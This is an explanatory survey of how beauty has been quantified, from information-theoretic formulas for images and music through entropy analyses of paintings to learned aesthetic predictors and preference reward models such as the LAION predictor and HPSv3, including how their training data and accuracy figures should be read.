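For the 8 by 8 images, N × H is 64. If a suitable language can describe the checkerboard in 10 bits, its M is 54/64, or about 0.84. The random dots need about 61 bits, so their M is about 0.05. This improves on the palette-only ratio, which gave both images 0. But like Birkhoff's formula, the new ratio gives its highest scores to the simplest designs. The half-and-half image scores at least as high as the checkerboard, and any more complex picture scores lower than both.

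Rigau, Feixas and Sbert computed their measures for paintings by Mondrian, Pollock and van Gogh, and their *Informational Aesthetics Measures* (2008) developed a set of such ratios. The ratios can describe how these painters differ, but they do not show that a painting with a higher ratio is better or more widely liked. Hernández-Ramírez observes in *Overcoming information aesthetics* (2016) that informational models of art have been less successful than their proponents expected and are unpopular with art scholars, mostly because they are quantitative.

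### Complex to look at, easy to process

In 1998, the Portuguese computer scientists Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso put complexity on top of the fraction. They thought that the best images are visually complex but easy for the mind to process. Fractals were their example, because a short formula can generate endless detail. den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing aesthetic measures for evolutionary art*, give the measure as

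M = IC / PC,

where IC is image complexity and PC is processing complexity. Both come from compression software.

To measure image complexity, the program saves the picture as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make the file smaller. It then divides the error this introduces by the compression ratio, which is the original file size divided by the new one. Suppose JPEG shrinks a plain picture to a tenth of its size with an error of 2, and a busy picture to a third of its size with an error of 9. The plain picture has an IC of 2/10 = 0.2, and the busy one has an IC of 9/3 = 3. To measure processing complexity, the program uses fractal compression, which describes parts of a picture as shrunken copies of other parts. The busy picture gets the higher M as long as its PC is less than 15 times that of the plain one.

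This avoids the preference for blank squares and also deals with noise. Random dots have a high IC, but no part of them resembles another part, so their PC is high as well. It is doubtful, though, that fractal compression models what people find easy. It handles a coastline or a fern well because each contains many small copies of itself. People also find faces very easy to take in, but that is because they have seen thousands of them, not because the parts of a face resemble the whole.

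### The shortest description for a given observer

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has built a theory around that kind of experience. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that the relevant description length depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face in memory and encode a new one by how it differs. A face close to the typical one needs few extra bits, and he thinks it will therefore seem more beautiful. In general, among patterns that an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one that this observer can describe most briefly. (One sentence in the paper makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but the rest of the theory requires the opposite.)

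Beauty in this sense can become dull, so Schmidhuber separates it from interest. If B is the beauty of some data D to an observer O at time t, then interest is the rate at which B is rising:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

Interest is the number of bits by which learning shortens a listener's encoding of a song. A listener might need 1,000 bits to encode an unfamiliar song. After a few hearings she has noticed that the verses share a melody, and she needs only 600. After ten more hearings she needs 590. Her encoding shrank by 400 bits at first and by only 10 later, so the song has become more beautiful by Schmidhuber's definition but much less interesting.

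On this account, both extremes are boring because they offer no progress. A dark room is easy to compress from the start, and television static never becomes easier to compress. The next song to play should contain something new but be familiar enough for the listener to learn it. No single mixture of the expected and the unexpected is ideal for everyone, which Schmidhuber presents as an advantage over the older informational theories. He mentions Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which tends to appeal more to people who have studied its principles. The theory could also explain why psychologists who looked for one best level of complexity got such inconsistent results, since the best level would differ between people and change as they learned.

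The evidence for Schmidhuber's theory is thin, and he describes his own account as informal. He illustrates it with two drawings he constructed from simple geometric rules, one of a woman's face and one of a butterfly beside a vase. He reports that people who understand how the butterfly drawing was constructed tend to appreciate it more. He also cites a study of visual attention in which a related quantity explained some patterns in where people looked, but people can look at things without finding them beautiful. He suggests a more direct experiment, in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding it felt. If the theory is right, the reward should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and disappear once there is nothing left to learn.

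One objection is that too many things offer compression progress. Someone who realises that a phone book is in alphabetical order can encode it much more briefly, but few people would find it interesting for long, let alone moving. Schmidhuber could reply that the progress ends at once, which would explain the phone book but not why a listener might return to the same Schubert song for forty years. He excludes pleasures that come from outside the learning process, such as a song's association with a first kiss. If many favourite works owe their appeal to such pleasures, his theory covers only part of what people call beauty.

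The word "comparable" also restricts the theory to ranking similar works, such as two portraits of similar people. Without this restriction, a blank canvas would be the most beautiful painting in any museum, because every visitor can describe it in a few bits. But the restriction means the theory can't rank a portrait against a landscape, a limitation it shares with Birkhoff's formula.

A recent proposal tackles the problem of noise in writing rather than pictures. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, say that earlier information aesthetics could not separate good surprises from gibberish. They measure quality by

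I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where X is a writer's choice and Y stands for everything that constrains it, such as character and plot. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the constraints are known. A good twist is hard to foresee but seems almost inevitable in context, so H(X) is high and H(X|Y) is low. Gibberish is just as unpredictable in context as out of it, so the subtraction leaves nothing.

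Zou and Xu also claim that a choice that satisfies all the constraints will automatically be surprising. That does not follow, because an obvious choice has little uncertainty with or without context, so both terms are close to 0. They tested the measure on 20 pairs of literary passages, using a language model to estimate the probabilities, and the better passage scored higher every time. But the weaker passage in each pair was a deliberately degraded version of the better one, so the measure detected damage to good writing, which is much easier than telling a good novel from a great one.

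### What the measures find in paintings

These measures have been more useful for describing art than for judging it. Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro (2018), in *History of art paintings through the lens of entropy and complexity*, analysed 137,364 images, mostly of paintings, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Their program slides a window of 2 by 2 pixels over each image and ranks the four pixels from darkest to lightest, which gives 24 possible rankings. It then computes the entropy of the rankings and divides it by the largest possible value to get H. H is 0 if the same ranking appears everywhere, which means the picture is locally very ordered, and 1 if all 24 are equally common, which means it is locally random.

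On the three 8 by 8 images, this method gives about 0.13 for the two halves, 0.22 for the checkerboard and around 0.7 for the random dots, so it separates images that pixel entropy could not. The second quantity is a statistical complexity,

C = H × D / D*,

where D measures how far the rankings are from being equally common, and D* is the largest value that D can take. C is 0 for a perfectly ordered image, because H is 0, and also for a perfectly random one, because D is 0. It is higher for images that combine some regularity with some variety. Plotting H against C gives each picture a position on what Sigaki and colleagues call the complexity-entropy plane.

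The path of the averages across this plane fits the usual periods of art history. Works from the ninth to the seventeenth century were more ordered than works from the nineteenth to the middle of the twentieth, and works made after 1950 were the most ordered. Sigaki and colleagues connect this with the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin's distinction between "linear" pictures, with clear outlines, and "painterly" ones, with blurred contours. Minimalism and Hard Edge painting, with their flat areas and sharp borders, lie at the opposite end of the plane from Impressionism and Pointillism.

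These are averages over many pictures, and H and C are much less informative about any single picture. When Sigaki and colleagues trained programs to identify which of 20 styles a picture belonged to from these two numbers alone, the programs were right about 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That is a respectable result for two numbers that summarise about a million pixels, but it is too inaccurate for cataloguing a museum's collection.

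The physical size of the paintings could also affect the results. The average image was about 900 pixels wide, so one pixel covers about 2 millimetres of a canvas two metres wide, but only a third of a millimetre of a panel 30 centimetres wide. The same window might cover a whole brushstroke on the panel but be too coarse to capture the brushwork on the canvas. Sigaki and colleagues checked that the number of pixels in an image made little difference, but this does not rule out an effect of the original painting's size.

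In *Compression ensembles quantify aesthetic complexity and the evolution of visual art* (2022), Karjus, Canet Solà and colleagues describe each picture with 112 numbers instead of two. Their program alters the image in different ways, for example by blurring it, removing the colour or keeping only the edges, then compresses each version and measures how much the file has shrunk. Turning the image into coarse blocks hardly changes the file size of a geometric Mondrian, but greatly reduces that of a crowded scene by Hieronymus Bosch. Each of the measurements has a plain interpretation. Karjus and colleagues applied them to 74,028 historical works to study questions such as which artists resembled their contemporaries and which seem to have been ahead of their time.

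For 750 coloured pictures of familiar things, the measurements accounted for 73 to 83 percent of the variation in people's average ratings of complexity, depending on the raters' language. The compressed size of the unaltered picture accounted for only 37 to 44 percent. For 400 abstract fractals, the measurements accounted for 32 percent and the compressed size for 10 percent. So compression can approximate how complex people think a simple drawing is, but a single file size does this less well than a range of measurements, and even the full range works much less well on abstract patterns.

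None of this predicts liking, and Karjus and colleagues state that they are not trying to predict what people find "aesthetic". A measure can help date a painting if it tracks something that changed over time, such as the sharpness of outlines, but to predict liking it would have to track something that affects how people respond. Sharpness of outlines distinguishes a Minimalist canvas from a Monet very well, yet many people love both and others like neither. Even an accurate measure of perceived complexity would not be enough, because Nadal and colleagues found that complexity clearly affected beauty ratings for only one of the kinds of picture they tested.

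### Using a formula to evolve pictures

Another way to learn what a formula measures is to search for pictures that score highly on it. In evolutionary art, a program starts with a population of random pictures, keeps those with the highest scores, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The score is called "fitness", a term from biology. In some systems a person chooses the survivors, but an aesthetic measure can choose them automatically.

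Den Heijer and Eiben compared four measures in this role. For each picture, a small mathematical expression computed a value for every point, and a table turned the values into colours. The program could combine or change both. They ran the program ten times for each measure, with 200 pictures over ten generations, and kept the five best pictures from each run.

Den Heijer and Eiben used four measures. The first was Machado and Cardoso's. The second, by Brian Ross and William Ralph, scores a picture by how closely the strengths of its colour changes follow a bell curve, a pattern observed in many fine-art paintings. The third used fractal dimension, which describes how thoroughly a pattern fills the space around it. A smooth line has dimension 1, a solid area 2, and a jagged coastline falls in between. Psychologists had found that people liked fractals with a dimension of about 1.35 best,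 so den Heijer and Eiben gave pictures with that value the top score. The fourth measure was the average of the other three.

Each of the three separate measures produced images with a recognisable look. Machado and Cardoso's measure produced simple shapes, often in primary colours, that reminded den Heijer and Eiben of 1960s pop art. Ross and Ralph's produced abstract images with gradual changes of colour, like the surface textures in computer graphics. The fractal measure produced swirling patterns from two well-known families of fractals that were among the program's building blocks.

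Den Heijer and Eiben then scored each group of pictures with all four measures:

| Pictures evolved with | Machado and Cardoso score | Ross and Ralph score | Fractal score | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and Cardoso | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Ross and Ralph | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Average of the three | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

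The scales differ, so only scores within the same column can be compared. Each of the separate measures gave its highest average to the pictures evolved with it. The fractal measure gave 0 to all the other pictures. The formula printed in the paper would give almost any picture a positive score, so the program presumably used a stricter version. The psychologists found which fractals people prefer, which doesn't imply that a picture with some other dimension is worthless.

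Searching with the average of the three measures produced pictures that looked much like those from Ross and Ralph's measure alone, not a blend of the three styles. Ross and Ralph's measure dominated the average because its scores were about 0.5 during the search, while the other two measures' scores were about 0.2. The pictures from the averaged search even scored lower on the average than those from Ross and Ralph's measure alone (0.081 against 0.199). Chance may have affected the exact figures considerably, because scores varied widely within each group and the search ran for only ten generations.

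The pictures' appearance also depended on the tools used to make them. Den Heijer and Eiben suspect that the primary colours came from a quirk of JPEG compression. Machado and Cardoso's own system had produced somewhat different pictures with the same measure, probably because it used other building blocks and colours. Many kinds of picture could score highly, and the search found those that its building blocks made easy to produce. Developers who tune image generators to raise learned scores run a similar risk of over-optimisation.

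## How does a model learn to predict aesthetic ratings?

Birkhoff and his successors chose the weights in their formulas themselves. In machine learning, researchers start with pictures that people have rated and a formula with adjustable weights, and a computer searches for the weights that reproduce the ratings most closely. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the ratings, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. What the model measures depends on who the raters were, what question they answered and which errors the loss function penalises.

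### From photography rules to contest votes

The first of these models still relied on hand-written rules. For *Studying Aesthetics in Photographic Images Using a Computational Approach* (2006), Datta, Joshi and colleagues used photographs from Photo.net, where members scored one another's pictures from 1 to 7. They wrote programs to compute visual features that they thought would separate pleasing pictures from displeasing ones. They then trained classifiers to sort the pictures, and used linear regression on polynomial terms of the features to predict the ratings. With polynomial terms, such as the square of a feature, the predicted rating can rise with a quality like brightness up to a point and then fall.

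Other researchers wrote features for the rule of thirds (placing the subject a third of the way into the frame), the golden ratio and colour harmony. With such features, anyone can check which rule raised a picture's score. But in 2011 researchers found that general-purpose descriptions of an image's local colours and edges predicted ratings better, even though they contain no photographic rules. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) complained that existing methods were accurate or interpretable but not both, and proposed learning visual attributes that people could still name.

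The Photo.net ratings had problems too. Some pictures had only two scores, and owners had often added decorative frames to the highly rated ones, so a model could do well by learning to detect borders.

*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) uses photographs from DPChallenge, a website where members enter photographs in themed contests and vote on the entries from 1 to 10. The dataset covers 1,447 contests, and each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210. It includes mediocre and disputed photographs, whereas an earlier dataset from the same site kept only the top and bottom tenth of 60,000. Programs had been classifying that earlier set with more than 90 percent accuracy, largely because the hard cases were missing.

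Murray and colleagues also tried removing photographs with average ratings near 5 from the training data but not from the test data. With the same number of training pictures, accuracy went up. A model seems to learn more from clear examples than from borderline ones, even when it is later tested on borderline pictures. HPSv3 later applied a similar idea much more strictly.

### Two pictures with the same average

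Suppose 200 people rate two photographs. For the first, 100 people give a 5 and 100 give a 6. For the second, 100 people give a 1 and 100 give a 10. The averages are

(100 × 5 + 100 × 6) / 200 = 5.5 and (100 × 1 + 100 × 10) / 200 = 5.5.

The standard deviation, which measures how far votes typically are from their average, is 0.5 for the first photograph and 4.5 for the second. A model trained only on averages gets the same label for both, even though half the voters detest the second photograph and hardly anyone minds the first.

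The votes on a photograph in AVA typically have a standard deviation of about 1.4. But one photograph from a contest called "Faceless" had an average of 5.46 and a standard deviation of 2.3. Many voters found it funny, and Murray and colleagues suspect from the comments that others found it rude. When they looked through pictures with similar averages, the ones that divided voters tended to have unusual subjects or styles. They were browsing rather than counting, but the pattern suggests that the average hides disagreement mostly for unconventional pictures.

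In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) tried to predict the share of votes each rating would receive. They took neural networks already trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced the last layer with one that has ten outputs, one for each rating from 1 to 10. The outputs add up to 1, and each is the predicted share for its rating. These shares determine the average and standard deviation of the predicted ratings.

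This needs a loss function that compares two sets of shares. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, considers only the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If every voter gives a picture a 5, and the model puts 10 percent on 5 and 90 percent on 6, the cross-entropy is the same as if it had put the 90 percent on 10. Talebi and Milanfar instead used the earth mover's distance, which treats the shares as piles of earth and measures the work of shovelling one arrangement into the other. In the squared form that they used for training, it is

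L = (1/10) Σ [F(k) − F̂(k)]²,

where the sum runs over the ratings k from 1 to 10, F(k) is the true share of voters who gave k or less, and F̂(k) is the predicted share. With 90 percent wrongly on 6, the two shares differ only at k = 5, and L = 0.81/10 = 0.081. With 90 percent wrongly on 10, they differ at five ratings, from 5 to 9, and L = 0.405. So the worse guess costs five times as much.

The same loss also distinguishes the two photographs that both have an average rating of 5.5. If a model predicts the first photograph's votes for the second, the predicted average is exactly right, but L is 0.2.

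Even a model of this kind tends to avoid extreme scores. Average ratings in AVA lie close to 5.5, and Talebi and Milanfar note that models trained on the dataset usually predict scores close to that value. If a model cannot determine whether an unusual picture deserves a 3 or an 8, a prediction in the middle keeps the expected loss low.

A later model, *VILA* (Ke, 2023), first learns from images and the comments users left on them, and then needs only a little further training to predict ratings. Comments often give reasons, such as a tilted horizon or lovely light, that a vote of 4 or 8 doesn't convey. The model achieved the best results on AVA at the time.

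### Inside the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The best-known aesthetic predictor is much simpler than NIMA. In December 2021, a developer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed CLIP embeddings for the photographs in AVA's training set and fitted a linear regression to their average ratings. Moving an image's embedding in the direction the regression found made generated pictures look more "aesthetic". LAION's first predictor was also a linear model on CLIP embeddings, fitted to about 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. Schuhmann trained the second version, which became the standard one, on far more data from three sources.

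AVA supplied the photographs. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) supplied AI-generated images, which volunteers made and rated through a bot on the chat platform Discord. LAION-Logos supplied logos, because Schuhmann wanted the model to judge lettering better. Taylor and colleagues, who tracked down all three sets, give these figures:

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
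| Raters | DPChallenge members | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| What people rated | The entry, within a themed contest | The image on its own | The image on its own |

Schuhmann's own account gives different counts, with 15,000 logos and 176,000 image-rating pairs for SAC. The SAC figures agree if he was counting ratings, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each have about 176,000 ratings, but the logo counts still differ.

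Schuhmann put each dataset into the training data once, so a SAC image with a single rating counts as much as a photograph with 210 ratings. If voters typically differ by 1.4 points, the margin of error is 1.4 for a single vote and about 1.4/√210 = 0.1 for the average of 210 votes. Errors in single votes partly cancel out over many images, but only if the raters differ at random. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings, so any bias they shared would not have averaged out.

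CLIP turns a picture into 768 numbers, which the program rescales so that their squares add up to 1. The first of the program's five layers expands these to 1,024 numbers, and the others reduce them to 128, 64, 16 and finally one, the score. Each number a layer produces is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant.

Networks of this kind normally have a non-linear step between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a public version of the predictor, contains the ReLU steps, but a comment mark in front of each one switches it off. Without them, the five layers collapse into one. Doubling a number and adding 1, then tripling the result, gives 3(2x + 1) = 6x + 3, which one multiplication and one addition could have done. In the same way, the whole predictor is equivalent to

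score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b,

where the x's are the entries of the embedding. The layers contain about 928,000 adjustable numbers between them, but 769 would be enough to compute the same scores.

Because every embedding has length 1, the score depends only on the angle between the picture's embedding and one fixed direction, given by the w's. Pictures whose embeddings lie closer to that direction score higher, and the predictor uses the same direction for portraits and logos. CLIP is a large non-linear network, so its embedding may already capture that soft light suits a face better than a circuit diagram. But if the embedding does not represent such a combination, the linear layers cannot compute it.

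Schuhmann also tried networks with ReLU steps, and some predicted the ratings with slightly lower error. He preferred the linear version because, "in our subjective view", it gave the most appealing results when it sorted LAION's web images. This is defensible, because the model was trained on contest photographs, AI images and logos but was meant to sort billions of pictures from all over the web. A more flexible model might have fitted the training pictures too closely to do well on the web images. But it means that the final choice of model depended on his own taste. Other biases came from the training data, including higher scores for realistic landscapes and portraits.

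### Contest votes and ratings on their own

AVA's ratings measure something different from those in the other two sets. DPChallenge voters judge an entry against a theme and the other entries, while SAC volunteers only rated the picture on the screen. Taylor and colleagues object that the LAION predictor treats both kinds of rating as the same quantity.

A contest's theme affects how people vote, but it is not part of the model's input. A superb photograph of a dog may get low votes in a contest called "Skyscape", and the model will then be trained to rate it as poor. Murray and colleagues found that voters tended to agree most in contests with no set theme, which suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere was about whether entries fitted the theme.

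Average ratings also differed between contests. The lowest averages included 4.75 for "At Rest", 4.79 for "Despair" and 4.80 for "Fear". An entry rated 5.5 in the "Fear" contest was 0.7 points above that contest's average, while a photograph rated 5.5 in another contest might have been only average there. Both have the same label in the training data, and a model might learn to give frightening pictures lower scores.

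Subtracting each contest's average from its entries' ratings would also remove real differences. Two of the five contests with the highest averages were open only to previous winners, whose photographs probably were better. People may also in fact like gloomy pictures less, in which case the low averages are part of what a predictor of liking should learn. The votes alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and nobody can try to separate the explanations once the ratings are pooled without contest names.

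The same score also means different things in AVA and SAC. An AVA rating is an average of about 200 votes, so it is rarely extreme, and 99.77 percent of the photographs have an average between 2 and 8. A photograph that averages 8 is among the most admired in AVA, while an 8 in SAC usually means only that one person liked the image, because most SAC images have a single rating. If SAC volunteers gave 9s and 10s freely, the predictor could learn to associate the highest scores with features common in AI-generated images, even if a typical person would have preferred the photographs.

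### Learning from choices

Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. People who use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 is another's 8, can still agree about which of two pictures is better. A preference model learns from such choices, usually through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each picture a strength e^r, where r is its score, and makes the chance of winning equal to the picture's share of the combined strength:

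P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r₁ turns this into the formula used for the ocean pictures. If picture A has a score of 2 and picture B a score of 1, then A wins with probability

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

If picture C has a score of 0, B also beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88. The formula cannot represent a circle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a circle can occur if the pictures have different strengths, such as a lovely colour scheme in one and a better likeness in another.

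Training makes the recorded winners as probable as possible. If r_w is the winner's score and r_l the loser's, the loss for one pair is

L = −log P = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)).

When the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.31. When it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. A pair in which the winner is ahead by 3 has a loss of only 0.05 and barely affects the weights. The PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS papers describe their loss in terms of the distance between probability distributions, but Ma and colleagues point out that it is the same function in different notation. Preference models therefore differ mostly in their data and in the network that processes the image.

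The meaning of P depends on whether the training data include every person's choice or only the majority's. Suppose 12 of 20 people prefer picture A. If the data contain all 20 choices, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(12/8) = 0.41, which gives A the correct probability of 0.6. If the data record only that A won, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes P towards 1. A model trained on majority verdicts may therefore rank pictures well but overestimate how many people prefer the higher-ranked one.

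### What the raters had to decide

The questions behind the preference models are not the same:

| Model | What raters did | Comparisons collected |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Ranked four images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 |
| PickScore (2023) | Clicked whichever of two images they personally preferred | 584,000 |
| MPS (2024) | Judged images on several dimensions of preference | 918,000 |
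| HPSv3 (2025) | Chose one of two images after weighing looks, fit to the prompt and coherence | 1.17 million |

A ranking of four images gives six pairwise comparisons. PickScore learned from the choices of people using an image generator for their own purposes, while the other three models learned from annotators' judgements. HPSv3's annotators were told to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how closely the picture matched the text.

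Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the wording of the question affects how people rank images. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". Two faces in every set were real photographs, and the analysis compared only these two, so differences in realism should not have mattered much. Under both wordings, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference, although with so few participants the evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.028). Even so, the result is a reason not to treat PickScore and ImageReward scores as measurements of the same thing.

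### How HPSv3's builders chose raters and pairs

To select annotators, Ma and colleagues first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Applicants then judged 20 of these pairs and had to agree with the artists on at least 16. Of the annotators who joined, 56 percent were women and 89 percent were aged 18 to 40, with 21 to 30 the largest age group. The annotators included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers.

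Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and they worked quickly. In two example records that Ma and colleagues print, the average times were 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answers took about one second. The published dataset has an agreement threshold of 90 percent, but Ma and colleagues trained the model only on pairs with a confidence above 95 percent. One example has a confidence of 0.98 although only eight of nine annotators picked the winner, so confidence is not simply the share of votes. If nine people chose at random, at least eight of them would agree about 4 percent of the time, so when few people vote, the rule lets through some pairs on which they agreed by chance.

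These high-agreement pairs make up 652,000 of the roughly 1.5 million in the final training set. Another 350,000 come from the PickScore data and 120,000 from ImageReward's. Ma and colleagues took 150,000 from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made among four versions of a picture. The last 250,000 come from HPDv2, the previous dataset in the series, filtered by a model of the same design as HPSv3.

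Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor to determine which real photographs counted as excellent before any annotator saw them. They wanted these photographs in the dataset as an upper limit on quality, so they collected about 5 million images from the web and selected some 58,000 that scored highest within their categories. They trained their own predictor on 20,000 rated images because the LAION model was strongly biased toward oil paintings.

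Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both the entrance test and the confidence rule discard disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would show up. An applicant with unusual taste is less likely to pass the test. If she does pass and prefers the stranger picture, her vote makes the pair more likely to be dropped.

The usual defence of leaving out close votes is that a 5–4 vote is weak evidence of which picture is better and adds noise to the training. The AVA experiment supports this, since leaving out borderline photographs made the classifier more accurate. But accuracy there meant predicting whether a photograph's average rating was above or below the middle of the scale, so the experiment does not rule out a loss for people whose taste differs from the average. A close vote is also evidence that two pictures should have similar scores, which a model trained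 only on clear winners has to infer.

### Scorers built on multimodal language models

The earlier preference models use CLIP or a similar network, BLIP, to process the picture. HPSv3 uses a version of Qwen2-VL with about 7 billion weights, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Ma and colleagues let training change all of its weights, whereas the LAION predictor leaves CLIP unchanged and learns only the final formula. The model processes the picture and the prompt together, and a small network on top turns the result into a score.

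HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty in its scores. For each picture, it produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the score as a draw from a bell curve with those values. It averages the Bradley-Terry formula over both curves to get the probability that one picture beats another. If the means are 2 points apart, that probability is 0.88 with no uncertainty and about 0.73 when each σ is 2. When a pair's vote is hard to predict, training can therefore increase σ instead of shifting the scores a long way to fit a vote that may have been careless.

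According to Guo and colleagues, VisionReward, another scorer from 2025, has labels for separate dimensions, such as lighting, colour and detail, and combines them by linear regression into an overall score. This makes it easier to see why a picture scored badly. The method resembles Birkhoff's, a weighted sum of nameable qualities, except that the weights come from data. Guo and colleagues complain that the score puts too much weight on brightness and positive emotion, which disadvantages pictures meant to be dark or sad.

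### How accurate are the models?

Researchers test a preference model on pairs that it did not see in training and count how often it gives the higher score to the picture that people chose. Guessing would be right half the time. Ma and colleagues report these percentages for four test sets, each named after the dataset it comes from:

| Test set | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS | HPSv3 |
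|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore's data) | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| HPDv2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 ranks first on three of the four test sets and a close second on the other. But its accuracy ranges from 67 to 85 percent depending on whose choices it predicts, so an accuracy figure for a preference model means little unless the test is named. Even a perfect model would not reach 100 percent, because people disagree about some of the pairs.

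The LAION predictor scores 76.8 percent on HPDv2 without access to the prompt, which is higher than ImageReward, which does have access to it. Plain CLIP, which mainly measures whether a picture matches its prompt, scores 65.1 percent. For the pairs in that set, people's choices seem to have depended more on how good the pictures looked than on whether they matched the prompt.

Models also tend to do better on tests that resemble their training data. PickScore beats every earlier model by several points on Pick-a-Pic but not on the other older sets, and HPSv3's largest lead is on HPDv3. To see what the new data contributed, Ma and colleagues trained the same network on other datasets. It scored 76.9 percent on the HPDv3 test when trained on the full mixture, but 66.6 with HPDv2 alone, 64.9 with PickScore's data and 63.4 with ImageReward's. So most of the lead comes from the data. This is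 probably partly because the data is better, since the full mixture also did best on the other three tests, and partly because the training pictures and annotators were similar to those in the HPDv3 test.

Accuracy also depends on the network. When Ma and colleagues replaced Qwen2-VL with CLIP, accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.5 percent. A smaller Qwen2-VL, with about 2 billion weights, reached 66.3 percent. Adding the uncertainty estimate raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.3 to 76.9 percent, but raised it by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic.

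The scores appear to match human judgments much better when they are averaged over many pictures. Ma and colleagues also used the models to rank 11 image generators by average score. The Spearman correlation with a human ranking was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.76 for the LAION predictor. A model that gets a quarter of individual pairs wrong can still rank generators well if its mistakes do not consistently favour one of them. A high correlation was also easier to achieve because there were only 11 generators and a few were clearly worse than the rest.

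## How far do people agree about what looks good?

Voters disagreed about some photographs in AVA, but we can't tell from the votes alone how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from carelessness.

Researchers measure how far people agree by splitting ratings into shared taste, private taste (a person's stable departures from shared taste) and noise. Noise is the change in a person's rating when they rate the same picture again, perhaps because they are tired or have just seen a better one.

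### The limit on any single score

Suppose the average ratings of four pictures are 6, 6, 4 and 4. One viewer, Anna, gives them 7, 5, 5 and 3, and would give the same ratings every time. Her private taste adds a point to the first and third pictures and subtracts a point from the other two. If a model predicts the averages perfectly, its scores will have a correlation of only 0.71 with Anna's ratings. It will also score the first two pictures equally, although she rates the first 2 points higher.

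In general, if shared taste has variance σ_s² and private taste has variance σ_p², and the two are unrelated, then the correlation between a perfect predictor of the average and one person's noise-free ratings is

r = σ_s / √(σ_s² + σ_p²).

When the variances are equal, as in Anna's case, r = 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model that gives each picture the same score for every viewer cannot exceed this correlation. If both kinds of taste follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means the model picks the picture Anna prefers in 75 percent of randomly chosen pairs. Noise in real ratings lowers both figures when researchers test the model.

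Psychologists who studied faces long reported that people largely agree about attractiveness. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) argued that they had misread the statistic they usually reported, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates how well one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. Averaging cancels individual differences, so alpha can be high even if individuals barely agree. If 80 judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10 with one another, alpha is still 0.90.

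To find out how much taste people share, researchers need to ask each person to rate the same pictures at least twice. The correlation between two people's ratings, typically 0.3 to 0.5 for faces, is not enough on its own, because one person's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. If people's ratings correlated at 0.40 with other people's and also at 0.40 with their own a week later, all the stable part of their taste would be shared.

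### How much of people's taste in faces is private?

Hönekopp did this in three experiments in Germany. Each judge rated photographs of faces on a scale from 1 to 7 and rated them all again a week later. The percentages below are shares of the total variance in the ratings, and the private share excludes noise. The last column applies the formula above to his results.

| Faces | Judges | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise | Private share | Limit on r |
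|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white | 31 white | 34.0% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 20 Asian, 20 Black, 20 white | 10 Asian, 11 Black, 10 white | 26.3% | 33.3% | 21.9% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 54 white | 100 students | 32.9% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.44 | 0.75 |

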